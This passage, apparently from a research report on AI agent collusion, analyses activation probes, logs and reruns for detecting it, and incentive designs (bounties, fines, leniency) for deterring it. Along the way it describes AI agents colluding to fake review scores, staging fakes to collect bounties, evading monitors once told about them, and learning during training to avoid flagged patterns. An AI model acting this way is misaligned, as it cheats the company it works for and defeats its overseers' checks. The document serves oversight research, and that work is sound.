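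They then trained two probes of their own. They trained the first on agents instructed to collude, using refusers and other harmless agents as counterexamples, and the second only on agents that were free to choose whether to collude.

| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
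| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The figures for the third row come from the best version of each probe. The first probe's fall from 1.00 to 0.61 when the instruction was removed suggests that it mostly detected the instruction. Removing the instruction also made the text unfamiliar to the probe, which may explain part of the fall. The drop was smaller, to between 0.75 and 0.80, on a code-review task and with two other models. The second probe kept more of its accuracy after the same change, so activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision.

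Another problem was that earlier tests scored committees after they had voted. Checking for votes for the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. Reading the public discussion doesn't help much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the option before the vote. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round detected only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

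A probe that detects instructions is still useful to a company that can't see them, for example if somebody has secretly given an agent new orders. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in the text. Their first probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set for 1% false alarms, it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest teams. A company would have to reset the threshold for each new setting, which it can do with episodes it knows to be honest.

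Probes can also lose accuracy when agents know about them. One detector caught 87% of attempts normally, 71% when the researchers told the agents about the monitoring, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents had not been trained against the probe, and agents that had been could be harder to catch. Probes also require access to a model's activations, so a company can't use them on agents it rents through another firm's interface.

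### Running the job again with one agent replaced

Idowu and colleagues propose recording agents' messages, actions and memory use by default so that auditors can reconstruct what happened. They recommend both random audits and audits triggered by a screen, and suggest replaying episodes with some of the communication changed or removed. Their paper compares remedies for human cartels with possible remedies for AI but doesn't test them. They think the fundamental difficulty is distinguishing coordination from correlation, and note that for new uses of AI nobody may know what honest behaviour looks like.

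Overseers may not be able to identify collusion from logs alone. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) concludes that monitoring the written reasoning of pricing agents can't detect their collusion. An agent can honestly explain why a high price is profitable without mentioning any agreement, because there may not be one. Rose and colleagues counted 229 collusive rounds in the setting where agents checked each other's work, but an AI judge found collusive reasoning in the agents' written explanations in only two. They add that some of the other rounds may have reflected poor judgement rather than collusion.

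Replacing an agent's partners gives more direct evidence. Suppose a reviewer approves 40% of the faulty files its usual coders submit. The investigator gives the reviewer the same files, this time submitted by agents from a different model family that have never worked with it. If the reviewer now approves only 10%, its working relationship with the coders accounts for the difference. If it still approves 40%, it may be careless or share the coders' blind spots. The investigator can check for shared blind spots by giving the files to a reviewer built on another model.

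This comparison doesn't need a separate competitive benchmark, because the team's own behaviour with a different partner serves as one. It also accounts for similarities between copies, because the files and the reviewer's model stay the same. But it can't show that the relationship is harmful. Coders might persuade a reviewer with good arguments, so the test should use files with known faults.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about 32 runs with each set of coders to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 10%, and about 200 with each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 10%.

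Reruns are therefore better as a second test than as a first. Comparing 32 runs each way for each of the company's 585 flagged episodes would take about 37,000 runs, nearly four times as many as the original work. The comparisons would confirm about 72 of the 90 real cases and about 12 of the 495 false alarms, so 85% of the confirmed cases would be real. This assumes that every real case has the larger effect and that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. A first screen with a 1% false alarm rate would cut the reruns needed by two thirds.

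Some episodes are hard to repeat because the investigator has to restore each agent's memory and can't reset the websites or people the agents dealt with. Agents that recognize a rerun as a test may also behave better than usual.

If a developer penalizes agents during training whenever a screen flags them, the agents may learn to avoid the flagged pattern while still colluding. Human cartels seem to adapt to screens too. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and auditing randomly chosen episodes.

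The verdicts below separate agents that compete in a market from agents that share a job.

| Test | Data needed | Agents that compete | Agents in a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price variation | Prices over time | Worth trying as a first screen | No, because steady results may be good work |
| Taking turns to win | Winners of each contract | Weak on its own | Only for traded favours, with random assignment |
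| Independence of bids | Bids and costs | Finds harmful dependence but not its cause | Only against isolated copies |
| Exchangeability | Bids and costs, or files with swapped names | Yes, with good cost data | Yes, if the company can swap names |
| Gaps between bids | Every firm's bids | Yes | No, because there are no bids |
| Regret audit | Prices, sales and a narrow range of costs | Yes, the best of the market screens | Only if regret measures the principal's loss |
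| Output test in a contract | Many rounds and a known competitive level | Possible but slow | No, because the competitive level is unknown |
| Machine-learning screens | Known cases of collusion | Yes, if the examples resemble the market | Not yet, because examples of uninstructed collusion are scarce |
| Activation probes | Access to the models' activations | Untested on market data | As a first screen, mainly for hidden instructions |
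| Reruns with one agent replaced | Saved states and files with known faults | Yes, if one party can run all the agents | Yes, the best second test |

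## Can reporting rewards, penalties and team design break up collusion but keep cooperation?

Statistical tests have to infer collusion from outside, but the colluders already know about it. Competition authorities use that knowledge by offering leniency, a reduced punishment for the first member to report a cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite the European trucks cartel. MAN revealed it and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers €2.93 billion. A company could offer its AI agents a similar deal, but its task is harder than the Commission's because it wants the agents to keep working together afterwards.

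### Leniency for cartels

*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) was among the first papers to analyse the two opposing effects of leniency. In its model, an authority sometimes opens an investigation into a cartel. If a member confesses, the authority convicts all the members immediately. If they all stay silent, the investigation takes another round and may fail. A convicted cartel competes for one round and then resumes colluding.

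In the three-firm market from earlier, each firm earns 12 in the cartel and 9 in competition, so collusion earns each firm an extra 3 a round. Suppose the authority opens an investigation one round in five, convicts half of the cartels that stay silent, and fines each member 40. An investigation costs a silent member an average of 0.5 × (40 + 3) = 21.5. A silent cartel goes about six rounds between investigations, and each member gains 18 from colluding in that time. That is less than an investigation costs, so the cartel isn't worth forming.

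If the authority cuts the fine to 5 for any firm that confesses, the members can agree to collude and to confess whenever an investigation opens. Each investigation then costs a member 5 + 3 = 8, which is less than the 15 the member gains in the five rounds between investigations, so leniency has made the cartel profitable.

Leniency helps the authority convict every cartel it investigates, and sooner, which frees staff to open new cases. Motta and Polo find that this benefit outweighs the harm if the authority lacks the resources to deter cartels outright. If it has so few resources that a silent cartel has little to fear, nobody confesses and leniency has no effect. They also find that leniency works only if firms can confess after an investigation has started, because before that the risk of conviction is too small to make confessing worthwhile.

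Evidence from the United States fits this last point. In 1993, the country extended leniency to cartels already under investigation, and the economists Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80–90% of leniency applications came after an investigation had begun.

The number of confessions doesn't show whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, because nobody can count the hidden ones. But a temporary jump in discoveries suggests better detection, and a lasting fall below the original level suggests deterrence. Suppose 20 cartels form each year and the authority discovers 10% of existing cartels a year, so the number of cartels settles at 200, with 20 discoveries a year. If leniency raises the discovery rate to 16%, discoveries jump to 32 and then return to 20 as the number of cartels falls to 125. If leniency also prevents half of new cartels from forming, discoveries eventually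 fall to 10.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested predictions from a model of cartel behaviour on all the cartel charges that American prosecutors brought over 20 years. The results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

Some economists would go further and pay cartel members to confess. Giancarlo Spagnolo's survey *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first firm or manager to provide hard evidence of an undetected cartel. Motta and Polo thought rewarding firms that had colluded was generally politically unfeasible, but a company that runs AI agents doesn't face that constraint.

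### Protecting the first to cut prices

A cartel member that cheats risks a price war. Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, proposes that online marketplaces remove this risk. If one seller cuts its price and others later cut theirs, the marketplace tops up the first seller's revenue to its level at the time of that seller's cut.

Suppose two sellers with no costs each charge 10 and sell 5 units, earning 50. One cuts its price to 9, sells 8 units and earns 72. The other retaliates by charging 5. The first seller eventually matches this price and earns 30 from selling 6 units, and the marketplace pays it another 7 per unit to bring its revenue back to 72. The price war now hurts only the seller that retaliated, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating. Each seller wants to be the first to cut its price, and prices fall to the competitive level in a single step.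 Since nobody then retaliates, the marketplace never pays anything.

The seller has to match its rivals' prices because it could otherwise sell one unit and collect almost all of the 72 from the marketplace.

Banerjee tested a simplified version of the rule on pairs of sellers that used Q-learning. Without the rule, the sellers learned to charge 14.87% more than the competitive price. The rule reduced this excess to 7.89%, and the marketplace paid no top-ups. The simplified rule requires the marketplace to know the sellers' costs, but it still cut the excess by more than a quarter when the cost estimate was 10% too low or 25% too high. In theory, the excess should disappear completely, so the learning algorithms responded only partly to the incentive.

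Sellers might stage a small price war and share the top-ups. Banerjee answers that no court would enforce the promise to share, because the agreement would break competition law. But the lysine producers made side payments for years without a court's help, and automatic contracts like those that Christoffersen and colleagues tested would let AI agents do the same.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee's 2026 rewrite of the paper, replaces the top-ups with an order book. Buyers agree in advance to buy part of what they need at a discount, and the seller that offers the lowest qualifying price gets all of these orders for a fixed period. In the paper's example, petrol costs sellers 1.00 and they have been charging 1.80. Buyers commit half of their demand for five rounds at 1.56. A seller that would earn 0.20 a round in a price war earns 0.5 ×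 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.38 if it wins these orders.

Prices were 11.75% above the competitive level in 100 training runs without the order book and 6.23% above it in 100 runs with it. The order book closed about 47% of the gap, or 36% when the sellers' costs differed. It is also harder to exploit than the top-ups, because the money comes from buyers who sign up only if they expect to save.

A reviewer's teammates might retaliate by rejecting its work later. The company could similarly protect the reviewer by guaranteeing its reward for the next few jobs, but the reviewer would then have less reason to do those jobs well.

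### How large a bounty has to be

In the team of two coders and a reviewer, honest work scores 60 and the fake raises the score to 90. The agents split the score equally, so each gets 20 for honest work and 30 for faking. Suppose that when one agent reports the fake, the company removes it, all three agents get 20, and the reporter also receives a bounty.

If the agents can't change the split, a bounty above 10 is enough, because the reporter then gets more than 30.

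If all three can report, a bounty above 10 is enough again, even with side payments. With a bounty of 12, each agent can get 32 by reporting first, so each wants at least 32 to stay silent, or 96 in total. The team has only 90, so no division satisfies everyone. Although the company pays only one bounty, anyone who gets less than 32 still has a reason to report before the others do.

More generally, a bounty has to exceed the collusion gain divided by the number of agents who can report, so letting more agents report is cheaper than raising the bounty.

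### Staging collusion to collect the bounty

A bounty of 12 also gives the agents a new way to make money. They can fake the score so that one of them can report it, then share the bounty. They receive 60 + 12 = 72, compared with 60 for honest work. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns to collude and report, in which case they wouldn't need side payments.

The company can prevent this by penalizing the agents that took part and didn't report. If the other two lose 6 each, the team receives 60 + 12 − 12 = 60 and gains nothing by staging the fake. The penalties have to add up to at least the bounty.

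But a penalty also makes silence more valuable to the agents who would be penalized. If only the reviewer can report and each coder would lose 6, each coder will offer up to 16 for the reviewer's silence instead of 10. The bounty then has to exceed 42, which makes staging a fake profitable again. Raising the penalties to match the larger bounty would make silence even more valuable, so the bounty would have to rise again.

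| Who can report | Bounty needed without penalties | Bounty and penalty that also prevent staging |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Above 30 | None |
| The reviewer and one coder | Above 15 | Bounty above 20, penalty of at least half the bounty |
| All three agents | Above 10 | Bounty above 10, penalty of at least half the bounty |

There is a simple reason why nothing works in the top row. When side payments are free and one agent controls the evidence, the team does whatever earns it the most in total. To break its silence, the company has to make reporting worth more than 90, but then the team would rather fake and report than earn 60 honestly. Once several agents can report, the company no longer has to outbid the whole team, because the agents compete to report first. (If some of each side payment is lost on the way, as in the example based on Tirole's engineer, a narrow range of bounties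 can work even with one reporter.)

Severe penalties can also replace the bounty. Suppose an agent that reports keeps its 20 without a bounty, while one that stays silent and is reported loses 40, leaving it with −20. Staying silent pays 30 if nobody else reports. An agent should therefore report if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that somebody else will. With a penalty of 6, the threshold is about 63%. This is why leniency depends on severe punishment for everybody else. *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) makes the same point about cartels, but also warns against relying on leniency too much.

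Bounties may also encourage false reports. If the bounty is 12 and the company's checks wrongly uphold 5% of false reports, a false report earns 0.6 on average. Charging 0.65 for each rejected report would remove this incentive, but it would also discourage agents from reporting something odd when they aren't sure what it means.

### How large a fine has to be

An authority can fine the group until no division of its remaining earnings is stable, instead of turning members against each other. In *Optimal Deterrence of Cooperation*, Gonzalez and Lardon (2016) calculate this fine as what the whole group earns together minus the most its members could earn by dividing their time among smaller coalitions.

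In the first example in this report, the grand coalition earns 60 and the best timetable without it earns 45, so the largest fine the group can bear is 15. That fine leaves the agents 45, and they can stay together only if each takes 15. With any larger fine, the core is empty. Gonzalez and Lardon call the divisions that are stable under the largest bearable fine the contraction core.

If the same team can fake another 30, but only when all three members take part, the fine rises to 90 − 45 = 45. By this measure, a team that fakes its score is three times as hard to break up as an honest one.

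Gonzalez and Lardon apply the idea to firms that choose quantities, using the gamma expectation that the others will split up and compete if anyone leaves. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and production costs nothing. With n firms, the fine is

(1/b) × [a(n − 1)/(2(n + 1))]² for up to five firms, and

(a²/b) × (5n − 9)/(36(n − 1)) for six or more.

In the market used earlier, a is 12, b is 1 and the cartel earns 36 a round.

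| Number of firms | Fine that breaks up the cartel | Fine per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 1.8 |

The formula changes because the members' best alternative depends on the number of firms. With fewer than five firms, they do best by working alone, and with six or more, they do best in groups that leave out one firm at a time. With five, the two are equally good. The fine stays below 20, which is 56% of the cartel's profit, for any number of firms.

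These fines apply in every round the cartel operates, so an authority that catches it only some of the time has to charge more. They also apply only to a cartel of all six firms. If five of the firms could still collude without a fine, the price would fall only from 6 to 4, which is still above the competitive price of 1.7.

A company that wants to keep its team together needs a different fine, one that penalizes the fake and otherwise leaves the team alone. If the company always detected the fake, any fine above 30 would make honest work more profitable than faking. With a screen that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs, the fine has to exceed 30/(0.90 − 0.05) = 35.3, and false alarms cost an honest team about 1.8 per job. A screen that catches only 38% of fakes but wrongly flags just 1% of honest jobs requires a fine above 81, but false alarms then cost an honest team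 only about 0.8 per job. A company that can impose large fines should therefore care more about avoiding false alarms than about catching every fake.

Simple learning algorithms respond to penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which platforms using Q-learning lost reward for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But a penalty like this would also punish a platform that charged more because it offered a better service. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions could discourage legitimate cooperation. They add that a developer can escape a sanction by releasing a slightly altered copy of the agent under a new name. Fining the agent's owner would avoid that problem.

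### The subsidy that holds a group together

The opposite of this fine is the cost of stability, which *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) defines as the smallest outside payment that gives the grand coalition a stable division. In the game where any pair can earn the full 60, the agents' shares would have to total 90, so the cost of stability is 30.

This payment can support collusion just as well as useful cooperation, though economists usually think of it as a way for a benevolent authority to support the latter. When any two of the three agents can fake 40, a stable division needs 105, but the team has only 100. If the company pays a bonus of 5 to teams that stay together, the agents can divide the proceeds of the fake without anyone wanting to leave.

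Making it hard for agents to leave a group has the same effect as paying them a bonus to stay. *Computing Stable Coalitions* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2015) shows that if keeping a group together takes payments of a certain multiple of what it earns, the group will also stay together without a subsidy when its members leave only if that would multiply their payoff by at least as much. Here the multiple is 105/100, so agents that wouldn't leave for a gain of less than 5% don't need the bonus. A company that makes it hard for agents to change teams may therefore stabilize collusion by accident.

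### Separating the reviewer's pay

Suppose the company gives the reviewer a flat 20 and divides the rest of the score between the coders. Each coder then gets 20 for honest work and 35 for faking. Without side payments, any bounty is enough to get the reviewer to report faking.

But if side payments are possible, the coders together would offer the reviewer up to 30 for approval, so a bounty would still have to exceed 30. The separation moves the gain from collusion to the coders but doesn't reduce it. To get the full benefit of the separation, the company also has to stop the coders from rewarding the reviewer, including through favours on later jobs.

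A reviewer on flat pay has no reason to help the team finish. The company can partly make up for this by rewarding the reviewer for catching planted faults and for passing files known to be sound.

### Keeping the reviewer's incentives private

Side payments are easier to agree on when everyone involved knows how much it takes to keep someone silent. In 2018, the economists Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang showed that a principal can make bribery harder by varying a monitor's pay at random and telling only the monitor the amount.

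Suppose a coder gains 10 by submitting an untested file if the reviewer lets it through, and loses 20 if the reviewer reports it. Later audits catch half of the reviewers that hide faults, and those reviewers lose their bonus for the job. If the bonus is 20, a reviewer that hides a fault loses 10 on average, so a coder that knows this has to offer at least 10 to keep the reviewer quiet. That would use up the coder's whole gain, so it tests the file.

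The company can get the same result for less by paying a bonus of 20 one time in three and nothing otherwise, without telling the coder which it will be. If the coder offers the reviewer 10, it is still left with nothing. If it offers a token amount, the reviewer accepts two times in three, and the coder's average gain is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. The average bonus falls from 20 to 6.7. Varying the bonus over the whole range from 0 to 20, in the right proportions, would reduce the average to 3.8.

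Hiding the reviewer's bonus from the coders should do little harm to useful cooperation, because they don't need to know it to do their work. But it works only if the reviewer can't prove what its bonus is. A reviewer with no bonus has a reason to claim a large one, since that could get it a bigger bribe, so a coder can't rely on what it says. A coder that can read the reviewer's instructions or memory, however, can find out the real bonus.

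### Changing the members of a team

Colluders that rely on future rounds to keep each other loyal need to expect to meet again. If an agent's discount factor is 0.9 but its team has only a 50% chance of staying together for the next job, its effective discount factor is 0.45, below the 0.57 that the three-firm cartel needed. The human equivalent of splitting up teams between jobs is staff rotation, which Idowu and colleagues describe as a way to stop regulators from getting too close to the firms they oversee.

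Rotation also weakens useful relationships. In the earlier example of two agents who keep each other working under joint pay, the company pays an average of 13.8 per agent when the discount factor is 0.9. At 0.45, each agent has less to lose by slacking, and the average rises to 16.3. Rotation doesn't help if the agents pool all their rewards, because they don't need future rounds to stay loyal.

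Replacing even one member can be enough to break up collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) studies markets in which one seller abandons the collusive strategy and learns to respond well to the others' prices. In large markets, this can lower every seller's price. But prices can stay high if the seller that changes is the one with the highest profit, so the paper suggests that regulators may do better to audit sellers with lower profits. Similarly, replacing one coder does not stop a fake that needs only the reviewer and the other coder.

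### Rules that a separate program enforces

All these measures change the game the agents are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues analyse such changes in general and report theoretical and experimental evidence that three of them reduce collusion.

*Institutional AI* tested governance rules on language models in a market like the one where Lin and colleagues saw firms divide up products. Some runs had no rules against collusion, some had a written ban in the agents' instructions, and some had public rules with penalties that a separate program enforced. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with enforced rules, while the written ban made no reliable difference. The firms in this market had no legitimate reason to coordinate, so the experiment couldn't measure how much such rules would hinder a team that needs to coordinate.

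### Copies and agents that don't respond to pay

Copies of one model that all pursue the team's total reward act like a team with free side payments and a single reporter, even if several of them can report. They don't care which copy receives what, so they compare only the team's totals, which are 90 if they fake and stay silent, and 60 plus the bounty minus the penalties if one of them reports. Any bounty large enough to make them report a fake also makes it profitable to stage one. Fining the whole team still works because it lowers the total.

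Other agents may not respond to rewards at all, so a deployed model may ignore a bounty that its instructions mention. Training can make an agent respond to rewards, but it reinforces only behaviour that occurs, and no agent tried to alert a human in the roughly 1,300 records from the Hugging Face incident. A developer might first have to train agents on examples of reporting before a bounty could reinforce it.

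| Measure | Cost to useful cooperation | If agents are copies with one goal | If agents don't respond to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties and penalties | False reports, and caution about sharing work | Fails | Fails |
| Fines on the whole team | False alarms punish honest teams | Works if the expected fine exceeds the gain | Works only if the owner pays and steps in |
| Protecting the first to break ranks | The protected agent may slack | Fails | Fails |
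| Separate pay for the reviewer | The reviewer has less reason to help finish the job | Fails unless training gives the reviewer its own goal | Fails |
| Private variation of the reviewer's bonus | Small | Fails, because the reviewer has no reason to refuse | Fails |
| Changing members | Agents do less to keep each other working | Works only if the new member is a different model | Works if the new member behaves differently |
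| Rules enforced by a separate program | Unknown for teams | Depends on whether penalties reduce the total | Works if the program can block actions or remove access |
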